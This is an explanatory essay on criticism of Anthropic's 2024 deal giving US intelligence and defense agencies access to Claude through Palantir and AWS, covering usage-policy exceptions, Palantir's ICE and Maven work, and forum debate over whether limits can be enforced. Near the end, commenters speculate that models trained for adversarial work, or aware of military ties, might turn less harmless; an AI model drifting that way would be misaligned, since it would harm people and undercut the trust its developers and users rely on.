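# Criticism of Anthropic's Palantir deal and the charge that it betrayed its safety branding

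## What Anthropic agreed to in November 2024, and what it had said about safety

Anthropic is the American AI company that makes the Claude large language models. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, and it presents itself as the AI company that puts safety first. On November 7, 2024, it announced a partnership with Palantir Technologies and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, that gave US intelligence and defense agencies access to Claude on classified systems. Palantir is a data-analysis contractor with a long and contested record of work for military, police and immigration authorities. Critics said the deal contradicted Anthropic's public image, while some Anthropic staff defended it. The argument returned in 2026, when Anthropic fought the Pentagon over limits on military use of Claude.

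The contract is not public, so anyone judging the accusation has to compare the press release and Anthropic's published rules for customers with what the company had said about itself.

### Safety branding up to 2024

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview, Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), that the group that left OpenAI shared two beliefs. The first was that models would keep improving, almost without limit, as developers put more computing power into them. The second was that computing power alone would not give a model good values, so safety work had to accompany scaling. This account differs slightly from the usual story that the safety-minded people walked out of OpenAI. The founders wanted to build very powerful AI, and to do it more carefully than others would.

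Anthropic explained its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It expected AI to have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and said that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. It warned that an AI system more competent than human experts might pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and that rapid progress might upset the balance of power within and between nations and start races in which companies or countries deploy systems they cannot trust. If safety turned out to be unsolvable, Anthropic wrote, its job would be to warn the world and help direct its efforts toward preventing dangerous AI.

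Anthropic justified building advanced AI by arguing that the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It concluded that safety researchers needed frontier models, the most capable in existence. This argument is behind the company's slogan about putting safety at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. As a sign of restraint, it pointed out that it had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before any public release. It also wrote that these concerns drove its decisions on deployment and partnerships, which is the closest thing in the document to a standard for a deal like the one with Palantir.

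Anthropic's legal structure also reflected its stated commitment to safety. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The trust itself is a body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who were to gain the power to elect a majority of its board within four years. Delaware law allows the directors to put the public purpose ahead of profit in a given case but does not require them to, and Anthropic said it did not expect the trustees to intervene in its ordinary commercial strategy. The founders saw little conflict between the public purpose and commercial success. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's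 *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales.

Anthropic mostly used "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe. In the Fortune interview, Amodei sorted the dangers by when he expected them: bias and misinformation already, misuse of models that know a lot of biology within a couple of years, and later, systems that act on their own and are hard to stop. The most extreme danger was existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Amodei called that risk real but not immediate, and put the overall chance of things going wrong at perhaps 10% or 20%. Military use of AI by a democratic government did not come up in the interview.

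In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay published in October 2024, about a month before the Palantir announcement, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up the technology quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei wrote that the plan would need close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments, so readers of the essay had fair warning of the Palantir deal. The essay also described AI-powered surveillance and propaganda as major tools of autocrats, and a skeptic could have the same worry about an intelligence agency in a democracy.

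Outsiders often took Anthropic's commitment to safety to mean more than preventing catastrophes. "Anthropic was supposed to be the good AI company," the ethical and safe one, wrote the journalist Sigal Samuel (2024) in an August Vox article, *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically*. Samuel was already disappointed because Anthropic was pushing back on a California bill to regulate AI, so the complaint that the company was falling short of its image is older than the Palantir deal. Other admirers saw no tension between that image and military power. In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, the political analyst Anders Corr (2025) called Anthropic the leading ethical AI company and urged the United States and its allies to adopt Amodei's strategy.

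### The announcement of November 7, 2024

In their joint press release, Anthropic and Palantir described an arrangement with three suppliers. Anthropic provided the Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Palantir provided its Artificial Intelligence Platform (Palantir AIP), the software through which agency staff would use Claude, and the secure environment that hosted Claude. AWS provided the underlying cloud infrastructure and SageMaker, its service for running machine-learning models. Claude had become available in Palantir AIP earlier that month.

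Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) described the Palantir product simply as a data analytics platform. The only worked example in the press release was commercial. An American insurer had used 78 AI agents built on Palantir AIP and Claude to automate much of its underwriting, cutting a two-week process to three hours. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the company was now bringing "this same asymmetric AI advantage" to the US government and its allies. Apart from this mention of allies, the release refers only to American agencies.

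Anthropic needed a partner of this kind because few companies may host classified data. Palantir's environment held accreditation at Impact Level 6 (IL6), which the Defense Information Systems Agency grants to cloud systems that meet some of its strictest security requirements. According to TechCrunch's report, *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, IL6 systems can hold data up to the "secret" level, one step below top secret. The accreditation concerns how well a system protects its data, not what an analyst or officer may do with a model running on it. The only published limits on such use were Anthropic's own.

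The tasks in the release were general ones:

- processing large amounts of complex data quickly
- drawing out insights, patterns and trends
- speeding up the review and preparation of documents
- helping officials make better-informed decisions in time-sensitive situations

For the last of these, the companies added that officials would keep their decision-making authority. This rules out handing the decision to Claude, but it doesn't limit the kind of decision, and an officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by software also keeps decision-making authority. The companies also didn't restrict the tasks to intelligence work. Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, spoke of better intelligence analysis and also of efficiency "across departments", while Sankar spoke of the agencies' "most critical missions". The wording was loose, and readers supplied their own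 details. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) reported the same day that the system would help agencies "prepare for operations", although the only preparation the release mentioned was of documents.

In their release, the companies did not name a customer agency or give a price. They also did not mention Anthropic's restrictions on use, although they used the word "responsible" twice.

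Nerdschalk's *Anthropic, Palantir and AWS Team Up to Provide AI Capabilities* described the deal as part of a wider trend, with Meta and OpenAI also seeking partnerships with US defense agencies. McKay wrote in *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* that AI vendors were attracted by both money and a larger role in national security.

### The government exceptions of June 2024

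The limits were in Anthropic's Usage Policy, its published rules on what customers may do with Claude, and in a set of exceptions for governments. Both had changed in the year before the deal.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from September 2023, barred customers from using Claude to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons". It also barred businesses from using Claude for covert tracking or battlefield management applications, and it had no special provision for governments. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 6, 2024, added a clause allowing Anthropic to sign contracts with certain government customers that fitted the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, provided that the restrictions and safeguards were adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The clause was still in the policy in June 2026.

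Anthropic announced the first use of this power on June 26, 2024, in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Anthropic also disclosed there that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were already on sale in Amazon's marketplace for the US intelligence community. It had therefore offered models to intelligence agencies before the Palantir deal, which added newer models and Palantir's software and explicitly included defense agencies.

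The exceptions let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic gave three examples: combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activities early enough for diplomacy to prevent them. All other restrictions stayed in place. A short page in Anthropic's help center, titled "Exceptions to our Usage Policy", repeated the terms and added domestic surveillance to the list of things that agencies still could not do. Set beside the general policy, the terms were these:

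| Use | General Usage Policy, June 2024 | Selected government agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | No item of that name, but no tracking of people or their communications without consent | Allowed where the law authorizes it |
| Disinformation | No creating or spreading of deceptive information | Ban remains |
| Weapons | No producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing | Ban on "design or use" remains |
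| Censorship | No identifying of content to censor for a government | Ban remains |
| Domestic surveillance | No tracking without consent, facial recognition or predictive policing | Ban remains, according to the help page |
| Malicious cyber operations | No unauthorized access to systems or networks | Ban remains |

The first row probably explains why Anthropic needed an exception. Intelligence services study people without their consent, and the general policy barred all users from doing that. Summarizing documents and sorting data, which make up much of the November task list, needed no exception.

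Anthropic told governments that its existing ban on the "design or use" of weapons would remain, but the weapons item in its June 2024 policy no longer mentioned use. The 2023 version had included the word "utilize". Other items covered some of the same ground, since customers still could not facilitate acts of violence or build battlefield management applications. But the June post was clearer than the policy it summarized about whether Claude could help to operate a weapon, as opposed to designing one.

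An Anthropic employee later confirmed publicly that the June terms applied to the Palantir partnership. Anthropic did not name the agencies it had selected or explain how it selected them. Its general policy made its Trust and Safety team responsible for detecting violations, but the company did not explain how that team, or anyone else, would check what users did on a classified network. Whether the limits could be enforced there became a main point of dispute.

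It was also unclear whether Anthropic had made all of the exceptions public. Both the June post and the help page introduced foreign intelligence analysis with the words "for example", which could imply that there were others. The more natural reading is that it was the only exception, because the next sentence said that all other restrictions remained. Anthropic did not commit to publishing any further exceptions it might grant. It did commit to regularly evaluating its partnerships and their impacts, but did not say that it would report the results. It also wrote that the exceptions "at present" covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a level on the company's own scale for matching safeguards to the danger a model could pose. Every Claude model then on sale was at that level, so the limit could affect only future models.

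### A broken promise or a disappointed expectation

People who accuse Anthropic of betrayal can mean two different things, and they need different evidence for each.

Anthropic did not promise in any of these documents to stay out of intelligence or defense work. Its 2023 policy comes closest, since it banned weapons and battlefield management with no exception for governments. But those were rules for customers, and Anthropic changed them publicly five months before it announced the deal. Anthropic made a stronger promise in June 2024, that the remaining bans would apply to government agencies too. Signing with Palantir did not break that promise, though letting an agency use Claude for domestic surveillance or to design weapons would have. Only the later history of the partnership can show whether that happened.

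Anthropic could have disappointed a fair expectation without breaking a promise. That would require only that people reasonably took it to be a company that would not make such a deal, and that Anthropic gave them cause. People understood "safety" differently. In Anthropic's own writing the word referred chiefly to keeping powerful AI under control, which is compatible with selling to intelligence agencies and the military, and Amodei's essay had gone further and treated military strength as part of the plan. Readers like Samuel associated "safe" with "ethical" and "good". Anthropic profited from its reputation for care. Amodei told Fortune that many early customers were businesses anxious about unpredictable models. A company that cultivates a reputation and earns money from it bears some responsibility for what people infer from it, even if it has promised nothing. How much responsibility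 depends on whether the inference was fair, given what Anthropic had also said openly about commerce and military power. The charge is either that Anthropic did something it had undertaken not to do, or that it encouraged people to expect restraint it never intended to show.

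## The first critics, and the objection to Palantir itself

Critics objected almost at once. They said that Anthropic was being hypocritical, that chatbots were too unreliable for intelligence work, that Anthropic was after money, and that Palantir was a bad company to work with. Critics often made these complaints together, but a person could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

Futurism, a technology news site, included all four in a short article the day after the announcement. It began, "So much for putting safety first." The framing spread to other coverage, including Landes's *'Ethical' AI Firm Anthropic Partners with Defense Contractor Palantir*, which cited Futurism and put "ethical" in quotation marks. Axios, by contrast, treated the deal as a procurement story, in which companies that already knew the government's contracting rules had an advantage.

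Futurism was careless with two details. It said the government exceptions covered "military and intelligence use", although the June terms allowed only foreign intelligence analysis and kept the ban on weapons. It also quoted the companies' list of tasks but left out the words that followed, about officials keeping their decision-making authority. Gizmodo's *Palantir Adds an AI Company to Its Arsenal* included both the bans and those words, and was still skeptical of the deal.

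### Hypocrisy and existential risk

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works on algorithmic bias, contrasted the deal with Anthropic's talk of existential risk. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google pushed her out, according to Fortune's *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to work for change from outside the industry.

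Her remark was part of a dispute that was already years old. Some researchers study the harm AI does now, through biased decisions, surveillance and the treatment of the people who label its data. Others worry most about future systems that could escape human control. Stanford HAI's piece *Timnit Gebru* covers a talk in which Gebru called exploitation one of the biggest issues in AI. She gave the example of about 200 content moderators on the outskirts of Nairobi, who watch violent videos for Meta's platforms for as little as $1.50 an hour.

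At a 2023 event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru described her first encounters with effective altruism, a movement that uses data to decide how to do the most good. More than ten years earlier, someone who had attended an effective altruist conference had told her why people should work on AI. The argument was that even a minuscule chance of a superintelligent machine wiping out humanity mattered more than anything else, because so many people might live in the future. Gebru thought this ridiculous. According to this secondhand account, the keynote speaker was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir.

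At the time she could ignore such people. She said they later came to dominate the funding and building of AI, and she named Anthropic as a company that had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism. As an April Fool's joke, Gebru and Hanna (2024) opened a podcast episode by announcing that they were "going all in on AI safety".

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, had helped lead protests at Google against military AI. She made a related objection, which Belshaw reproduced in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argued that talk of extinction implies that everyone should wait until the most privileged people are in danger before treating a risk as serious.

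Some critics go further and call the talk of extinction marketing. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech* noted that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all on record that AI could lead to human extinction. Such warnings make the product sound powerful, though they are an odd way to sell it. The AI researcher David Krueger rejected the marketing theory in testimony to Canadian members of parliament, available on openparliament.ca. He said that the concerns went back decades, to long before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and that it was "demonstrably false" to call them a corporate stunt, though he allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate.

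The charge of hypocrisy is true only if Anthropic disbelieved its own warnings, or believed them and signed a deal that by its own reasoning made the danger worse. The deal is weak evidence of disbelief. A person can fear extinction and also want American intelligence agencies to have good software, and Amodei had argued for something close to that a month earlier. The evidence for the second possibility is stronger, because Anthropic itself had warned of races in which countries deploy AI they cannot trust, and selling to one side's military could feed such a race. Amodei's answer was that democracies need to be ahead, so the remaining dispute is about whether a lead makes such a race safer or speeds it up.

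Another version of Gebru's complaint doesn't assume that Anthropic was insincere. A company that defines safety mainly as preventing catastrophe can sell to intelligence agencies with a clear conscience, and the fault lies in the definition. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) similarly argued that Anthropic understood safety as something built into the model's programming. That criticism is only partly fair, since Anthropic also restricted what customers could do.

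### Errors, leaks and money

Futurism's second complaint was that chatbots have a reputation for inventing facts, or "hallucinating", and for leaking sensitive information, which seemed dangerous where lives could be at stake. Palantir's IL6 accreditation gave some protection against leaks to outsiders, but it could not by itself stop a model from showing one cleared user something meant for another. That would depend on how Palantir set up access.

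The harm from invented facts depends on how common they are and whether anyone catches them. A false detail wastes a few minutes if an analyst checks the summary against the original document, but in a hurried warning of an attack it could get people killed. The announcement covered both kinds of work, and Gizmodo noted that outsiders did not know what the "time-sensitive" decisions were or how closely they were connected to killing. Gizmodo added that defense and intelligence agencies were exempt from the rules that made other federal agencies disclose their uses of AI. Outsiders therefore did not know the error rate.

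The companies answered that officials would still make the decisions. This helps only if officials have the time and confidence to overrule the software. Feng and Stanley (2026), in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign*, wrote for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that human oversight of AI "always seems to fall by the wayside". They were writing about immigration software, and "always" is too strong, but the worry applies to any office that has to work fast. Anthropic later took a similar position during its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, arguing that some uses went beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably, as Nazzaro reported in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*. The reliability objection is therefore a good one against particular tasks but a weak one against the whole deal, much of which concerned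 sorting and summarizing documents.

Futurism asked whether Anthropic was "simply following the money" as it prepared to raise funds at a rumored valuation of $40 billion, but gave no evidence beyond the rumor. The Daily Upside's *AI Startup Anthropic to Partner With Palantir, AWS* made the commercial case more fully, calling defense a "potential goldmine" that carried a risk of social backlash. OpenAI had dropped its opposition to military uses earlier that year, and Meta had just opened its Llama models to defense contractors. There had already been backlash at Google DeepMind, where about 200 employees, roughly 5% of the staff, had signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with defense organizations.

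Money was surely one of the reasons, and Anthropic had never hidden its commercial ambitions. To show that money was the decisive reason, a critic would need evidence that Anthropic gave up a safeguard to win the business, or that it would have refused the same deal at a lower price. Without a published price, outsiders couldn't tell how much the deal added to Anthropic's valuation. Anthropic had sold itself as different from its competitors but was entering the same market at about the same time as they were, which is more embarrassing for it than the rumor.

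### What Palantir had done by November 2024

The objection to Palantir itself is the most extensively documented. Most of the documentation concerns Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that arrests and deports immigrants.

In September 2014 ICE awarded Palantir $41.6 million for a case management system, according to the award notice in SAM Daily (2014). This became Investigative Case Management (ICM), which agents use to build and track their cases. EPIC, a privacy group that sued ICE for records about the work, also described FALCON, a second Palantir product for searching and analyzing large amounts of data. Biometric Update's *Palantir, ICE and the quiet expansion of a biometric dragnet* explained that FALCON's strength was surveillance and data mining, with bulk searches and a mobile app for GPS tracking, while ICM was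 a narrower system for keeping case files.

Palantir defended this work by distinguishing between two branches of ICE. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) pursues cross-border crime, while Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) detains and deports people. A Palantir spokesperson told the New York Times that the company worked for HSI and added, "We do not work for E.R.O." But in a privacy assessment of ICM, DHS (2016) had already listed ERO personnel as users of the system, though the primary users were at HSI.

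ICE's planning papers then contradicted Palantir more directly. The Intercept's *Peter Thiel's Palantir Was Used to Bust Relatives of Migrant Children* (2019) published a May 2017 document about a joint HSI and ERO operation. The document recommended that agents log each unaccompanied child at the border in ICM. If they learned enough about the child's parents or relatives, they were to send a linked case through ICM to a team near the family. That team could arrest the relatives and anyone else it found without legal status. ICE told The Intercept that the operation led to 443 arrests, 35 of them criminal, and 38 prosecutions.

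Palantir also worked for police departments. Feng and Stanley recalled that in 2018 the ACLU had criticized Palantir's role in a New Orleans database that gave people "threat scores". This was a form of predictive policing, which uses data to forecast who will be involved in crime or where it will happen. Karp disputes that label for Palantir's police software. Anthropic's general Usage Policy barred customers from using Claude for predictive policing, so by the ACLU's account, Anthropic had chosen a partner that had already built a kind of tool the policy prohibited.

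Palantir also worked on Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone footage with AI. Palantir took over from Google, which let its contract lapse after employees protested. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other data on one screen, marks possible targets, and sends a human's decision to strike to the weapons. The military has presented it as support for human decisions. By 2024 it had helped choose targets for American airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

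The Department of Defense's *Contracts For May. 29, 2024* (2024) recorded a $480 million Army contract for a Maven prototype, to run until May 2029. The Army solicited one bid and received one. Futurism and Gizmodo both mentioned the contract, which came less than six months before the Anthropic announcement.

So Anthropic could have known about the family arrests, the New Orleans project and Maven before it signed. It could also have pointed out that Palantir's work for ICE had shrunk. According to an internal Palantir page that leaked in 2025, published in 404 Media's *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database*, ICE replaced FALCON with its own software in late 2022, when FALCON had almost 3,700 active users. From then until March 2025, Palantir's only work for HSI was ICM.

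### What came later

Anyone who says Anthropic should have refused the deal in 2024 because of Palantir's part in the second Trump administration's mass deportations is relying on hindsight, though not entirely. Donald Trump had promised mass deportations during his campaign, and he won the presidential election the same week the deal was announced.

Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025) reported that ICE gave Palantir $30 million in mid-April 2025 for ImmigrationOS, a new tool to support deportation. Axios noted that Palantir had also worked for ICE under Presidents Obama and Biden. On the leaked page, Palantir told its staff that the new work was "substantially distinct from our historical scope" and would extend to ERO. The work included finding people with final deportation orders, tracking those who left voluntarily, and planning the logistics of removal.

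Feng and Stanley described another Palantir system, ELITE, which shows ICE officers possible targets on a map and scores how reliable each address is. They also described a Palantir program that uses generative AI to summarize and translate tips from the public, but did not name the model it uses. The *Palantir Factsheet* (2026) from AFSC, a Quaker advocacy group, put Palantir's ICE contracts for 2011 to 2026 at more than $287 million. It also listed a February 2026 purchasing agreement with DHS worth up to $1 billion.

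The Army also added $795 million to Palantir's Maven contract in May 2025, raising its ceiling to $1.275 billion, according to OrangeSlices AI's *US Army awards $795M Mod to Palantir contract*. Claude later became part of Maven.

### "The anti-surveillance company"

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has for more than a decade rejected the charge that the company spies. He did so most bluntly in a March 2026 speech, while discussing the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. He argued that military work is different from surveillance. *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Despite what everyone thinks, Palantir is the anti-surveillance company." He added that every technical expert knew this.

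He expanded on this in an interview with Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products*. Karp was "very sympathetic" to arguments against using such products inside the United States and wanted Silicon Valley to set its own limits there. But he argued that the Pentagon should have "wide license", because China, Russia and Iran would build the same tools anyway. Mathews also reported that Palantir had set up a privacy and civil liberties team early on, and an ethics hotline for employees.

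Karp's claim is true in a narrow sense. Palantir's customers mostly bring their own data, and software can limit what each official sees and record who looked. For example, DHS enabled ICE's internal investigators to audit the use of ICM. These controls restrain an individual officer who wants to look up an ex-wife, but they do little against an agency that has decided to find as many people as it can, which is what ELITE is meant to help with.

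The fact that Palantir leaves data collection to others doesn't settle much either. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists told Nazzaro that the limit on surveillance used to be collection and "is now on analysis capabilities", which Palantir sells. In its own leaked defense, which was more modest than Karp's slogan, Palantir promised better data and "fair treatment" for immigrants but conceded that it would not be able to address many of the risks. Laura Rivera, a lawyer at Just Futures Law, told 404 Media that this language "inverts the reality" of the deportations.

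### Whether Anthropic answers for its partner

Even if Karp is wrong, Anthropic doesn't necessarily share the blame. The November deal covered intelligence and defense agencies, and ICE had been using ICM for years before Claude existed.

Feng and Stanley proposed four tests of how much blame a supplier deserves, and meant them for Palantir. A company is more culpable if it generated the demand, if it built something custom, if few others could have built it, and if it tailored the product to abusive goals. Nobody would blame Microsoft, they wrote, just because border officers used an Excel spreadsheet. By these tests, Anthropic bore little responsibility in November 2024 for Palantir's immigration work. Claude was a general product, and Palantir had announced in August that it would offer Microsoft's language models to the same kinds of customer. Anthropic does worse on the test of whether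 others could have built the product, since only a few companies can build frontier models.

Anthropic also contributes indirectly. Palantir AIP depends on plugging in the best available models, as Gioino explained, and a better platform helps Palantir win contracts of every kind. Anthropic therefore has some share in Palantir's success, but so does every other supplier, including Amazon, which provides servers, and it would be odd to hold all of them responsible for a deportation.

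Palantir's record matters more as evidence of how the partnership would work. Anthropic had promised that Claude would not be used for domestic surveillance or weapons, and customers would use Claude through software that Palantir ran. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp told Mathews. A reseller in that position needs to be candid about who uses its products and for what, and the one time outsiders could check such a statement against ICE's documents, it was false. By 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer was summing up Palantir's ethical red lines as "lol". Anthropic doesn't have to answer for ICM, but it does have to explain why it trusted Palantir to uphold its limits where Anthropic could not check for itself, and it gave no public explanation in November 2024.

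## The argument on LessWrong and the EA Forum

Gebru objected to the deal but also dismissed the fear that AI could cause human extinction. Other critics shared that fear, as did the people who defended Anthropic against them. The two sides argued on LessWrong, a forum known for its discussions of AI risk, and on the EA Forum, which serves effective altruists. Prominent people in these communities had encouraged engineers to work at Anthropic, so they had some reason to ask whether it was still the company they had recommended.

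### Hubinger's defense

Evan Hubinger leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and part of his team's job is to find where Anthropic may be getting safety wrong. When someone asked whether he supported the Palantir partnership, he answered in *evhub's Shortform*, his page of short posts on LessWrong. He disclosed that he worked for Anthropic and had run the post by the company, but said the views were his own. He also says on his EA Forum profile that the views in all his posts are his own.

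He wrote that Anthropic had been very open with its staff about the deal and that it had not surprised him. He argued that anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously has to engage with the US government, and that trying to block it from using AI is "not a viable strategy". He thought some lines would need careful thought before anyone crossed them, but using Claude for intelligence analysis seemed "definitely fine".

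Hubinger then worried about "Everything-Bagel AI Safety", in which a company must prevent every possible misuse of its models by the government as well as focus on catastrophic risks. He adapted the phrase from the journalist Ezra Klein, who had criticized "everything-bagel liberalism", the habit of loading a public project with so many worthy goals that it fails at its main one.

Hubinger's point about engagement isn't enough to support his conclusion. A company can engage with a government by sharing research or letting officials test its models, without deploying them on a classified network. Anthropic also couldn't block the government from using AI, only decline to supply it. The bagel argument is better because people who work on safety have limited time, but turning down a contract takes less of that time than policing one.

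In another thread on Hubinger's page, about what Anthropic should do differently, a commenter argued more fully for putting accidents ahead of misuse. The commenter said that preventing misuse usually means taking sides in zero-sum conflicts, whereas everyone can agree that human extinction is bad. The commenter also blamed much of the AI race on founders who feared that someone else would build powerful AI first and impose the wrong values. This argument supports Hubinger's priorities but not the deal, because a company that supplies one country's intelligence and defense agencies has taken a side.

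Some commenters who didn't work for Anthropic agreed with Hubinger. One, a self-described "common critic of Anthropic", thought that military technology and intelligence analysis hardly add to the risks from AI. This critic worried more that working with the Defense Department would cloud Anthropic's judgment and make it harder for the government and the public to hold the company accountable. Another commenter mostly agreed, but thought that some autonomous weapons would make coups and loss of control over AI easier. This commenter weighed that danger against the benefit of a more secure United States, called the net effect unclear, and guessed that Anthropic's ban on weapons work was too strict.

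Someone else suggested that Anthropic would gain experience deploying models in high-security environments. That could be useful to a company that expects to build models others will want to steal, but Palantir and AWS ran the environment in this case and would have gained much of the experience.

### What the government would do without Claude

One defender thought that without Anthropic, the government was far more likely to build its own large language models on the National Security Agency's (NSA) computing clusters than to go without, as opponents assumed. Someone who replied accepted that premise but preferred that outcome. They argued that the NSA would not sell the result to countries like Saudi Arabia, could better keep people and code from leaking to other companies, and would not signal to everyone in San Francisco that such work was morally acceptable.

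Tao Lin, another commenter, thought the partnership was probably good but disputed the claim that nobody could keep the government away from AI. Lin wrote that bureaucracy blocks many military projects and that an exclusive deal with an old-fashioned contractor might delay military AI by two years or more.

None of them gave much weight to the most likely alternative, another AI company. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude in 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement within hours to supply classified systems, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026). This is weaker evidence about 2024 than about 2026. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, during the same dispute with the Pentagon, that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks. If Anthropic had refused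 in 2024, agencies would probably have waited somewhat longer for a comparable model, though nobody in the debate could say how long.

If agencies could easily have found a substitute for Claude, as some defenders of the deal argue, the deal did little harm, but it also did little for American security. To claim a benefit, they have to say what Anthropic brought that a substitute would not. The best candidate is its restrictions, which other suppliers might not have insisted on, but these help only if they restrain someone.

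### Limits that nobody outside can check

Hubinger had defended intelligence analysis, but a commenter pointed out that the November announcement did not limit the deal to that. The commenter wrote that American agencies also run disinformation campaigns, such as one against vaccines in the Philippines. The commenter said Anthropic should publish any promises it had that agencies would not use Claude this way, and explain how it would enforce them.

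An Anthropic employee checked inside the company and replied that the June 2024 terms still applied, including the ban on disinformation campaigns. Another commenter asked why anyone should expect agencies to obey. Edward Snowden's leaks had shown that agencies exceeded the legal limits on domestic spying, and American agencies had run disinformation campaigns on Facebook despite its ban. The skeptic proposed that a few Anthropic employees review how agencies used the models in practice. If secrecy made that impossible, the skeptic saw no good reason to think the contract would stop an agency that badly wanted to go beyond it.

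This objection is serious but slightly overstated. Most officials are not looking for ways to breach an agreement. Agency lawyers can cite a contract when they advise against a project, and a whistleblower can point to it. But a contract doesn't enable Anthropic to detect violations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote that in January 2026 Anthropic "came to suspect", through its partnership with Palantir, that the military had used its AI in an operation. This suggests that Anthropic could not inspect how its AI was being used.

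Anthropic could not have responded quickly if it had found a breach, either. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon, noted that under its contract the company could not suddenly cut the military off from Claude, even if it strongly objected to a use.

An EA Forum user similarly argued that a written policy could not guarantee how agencies used Claude, especially when the model ran on Amazon machines that Anthropic did not control and could not inspect. Anthropic had said it would consider an agency's willingness to keep talking with it when setting the terms. The user called this lip service until Anthropic had a proven way to check how Claude was used. Inspection by Anthropic employees with security clearances might have helped, but an agency would have had to let a supplier watch its secret work, and those employees could not have told the public what they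 saw.

The LessWrong skeptic also distrusted the words "for example" in the government exceptions, which sounded to them like a carefully phrased non-denial that left room for an unpublished exception allowing disinformation. That reading is strained, but Anthropic could have removed the doubt by promising to publish every exception it granted, as the skeptic suggested and a commenter in the other thread also asked. The skeptic added that very few employees had probably seen the contracts, so a colleague's assurance might be secondhand.

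The same person told Anthropic's staff to treat the deal as a test case for alignment. Their job is to design mechanisms that keep a powerful agent within agreed bounds, but here they had no way to make all the exceptions public or to make sure that agencies followed the rules. The comparison is apt because an alignment researcher would not accept a model's promise to behave as proof that it will.

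Another commenter doubted that the rules would last, even if agencies obeyed them. This person argued that usage policies are not commitments, so readers should expect Anthropic to allow weapons development if it became profitable enough, and should not call that a broken promise. Anthropic had already rewritten its policy in June 2024 to accommodate governments, which supports the prediction. The argument about broken promises is less convincing, because an employee had just cited the June terms publicly to reassure critics. Anthropic may change its policies, but people have some right to complain if it drops rules it used to reassure them, and it owes them notice and a reason.

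### Effects on the model and on the people who build it

One commenter guessed that military work would make the risks from AI somewhat worse. The commenter saw about a 15% chance that alignment is easy enough for ordinary techniques to solve. In that case, training would be a large part of what restrained powerful models, and more could go wrong if they were trained for lethal or adversarial work. Because researchers understand so little about alignment, the commenter was wary of confidently dismissing the simple argument that models trained to kill would kill more, and thought it reasonable to expect this until someone produced a decent counterargument.

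The Palantir deal covered existing models and included no announced training for lethal work, so the objection was about where the partnership might lead. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic was the first company to provide custom models for national security customers. That is closer to what critics feared, although a model adapted for intelligence analysts is very different from one trained for lethal work.

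In a later LessWrong discussion, a commenter suggested that future versions of Claude would learn from their training data that Anthropic worked for the military, and that this knowledge would nudge them toward a less harmless character. The commenter gave no evidence that the effect would be large enough to matter.

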